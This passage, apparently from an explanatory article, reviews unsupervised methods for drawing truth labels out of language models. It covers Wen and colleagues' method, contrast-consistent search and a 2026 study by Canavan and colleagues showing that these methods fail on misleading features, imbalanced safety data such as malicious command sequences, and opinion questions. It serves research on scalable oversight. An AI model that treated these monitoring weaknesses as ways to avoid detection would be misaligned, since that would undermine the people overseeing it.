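The mirror-image problem seems to matter less here because the labels are words. Swapping every "true" and "false" might leave the labels equally consistent, but a model that understands the words should find the swapped labels less plausible. An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, looks inside a model for a pattern that gives opposite values to a claim and its negation. The pattern doesn't show which value means "true", so Wen and colleagues checked both possibilities against the benchmark labels and reported the better result. Even with this advantage, contrast-consistent search did worse than their method on all three benchmarks where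 they compared them.

Wen and colleagues' method depends on the right concept being salient, meaning that the model already represents it clearly and connects it with the task. To show how the method can fail, they made a dataset of poem pairs in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The model had no basis for inferring this preference, and the method did no better than random guessing. The method also seems unlikely to help with 119 if nothing in the model indicates that the number is composite, since it can only bring out information the model already contains.

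### When another concept fits better

A more serious problem arises when the model finds a coherent pattern that isn't the truth. In 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several unsupervised methods on datasets designed to cause this and two other problems, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The methods included a version of Wen and colleagues' search that takes less compute, but not the full search. This version repeatedly relabels items using its previous labels as examples, and often produces similarly accurate labels.

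The first group of datasets contained misleading features. For example, some mathematics solutions agreed with the user's opinion and others didn't, regardless of whether they were correct. This made all the methods less accurate. Changing the tense of the sentences had little effect, probably because the models don't treat tense as important. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even though the prompt asked which ones were true. A panel of models that did this might agree strongly, and its labels might be highly consistent with each other.

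Other datasets had far more of one kind of item than the other. This is common in safety work, where a tester may be looking for a few harmful actions among thousands of harmless ones. The methods had to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They did poorly even with the evenly split set, partly because they picked up on features such as length, and often did worse with the uneven ones. But most methods did surprisingly well on mathematics solutions, even when almost none of the training solutions were correct.

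The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but many methods were at least as confident about the opinions. The relabelling method marked all the politically liberal answers correct. This matters particularly for hard tasks, because a tester needs to know when a model treats a question it can't answer as if it had a clear answer.

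Canavan and colleagues tried combining several predictors, in the hope that at least one was right. They also tried adding labels from a much easier task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. Both approaches sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three problems.

Some of these datasets are artificial, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Stronger models might do better. But ordinary benchmarks could easily make these methods look more reliable than they are, because benchmark items are often balanced and truth is often the clearest pattern in them. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on labelled datasets that include the problems that would arise in real use. Otherwise, a method for detecting rule-breaking that people can't recognise could fail for a long time before anyone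 noticed.
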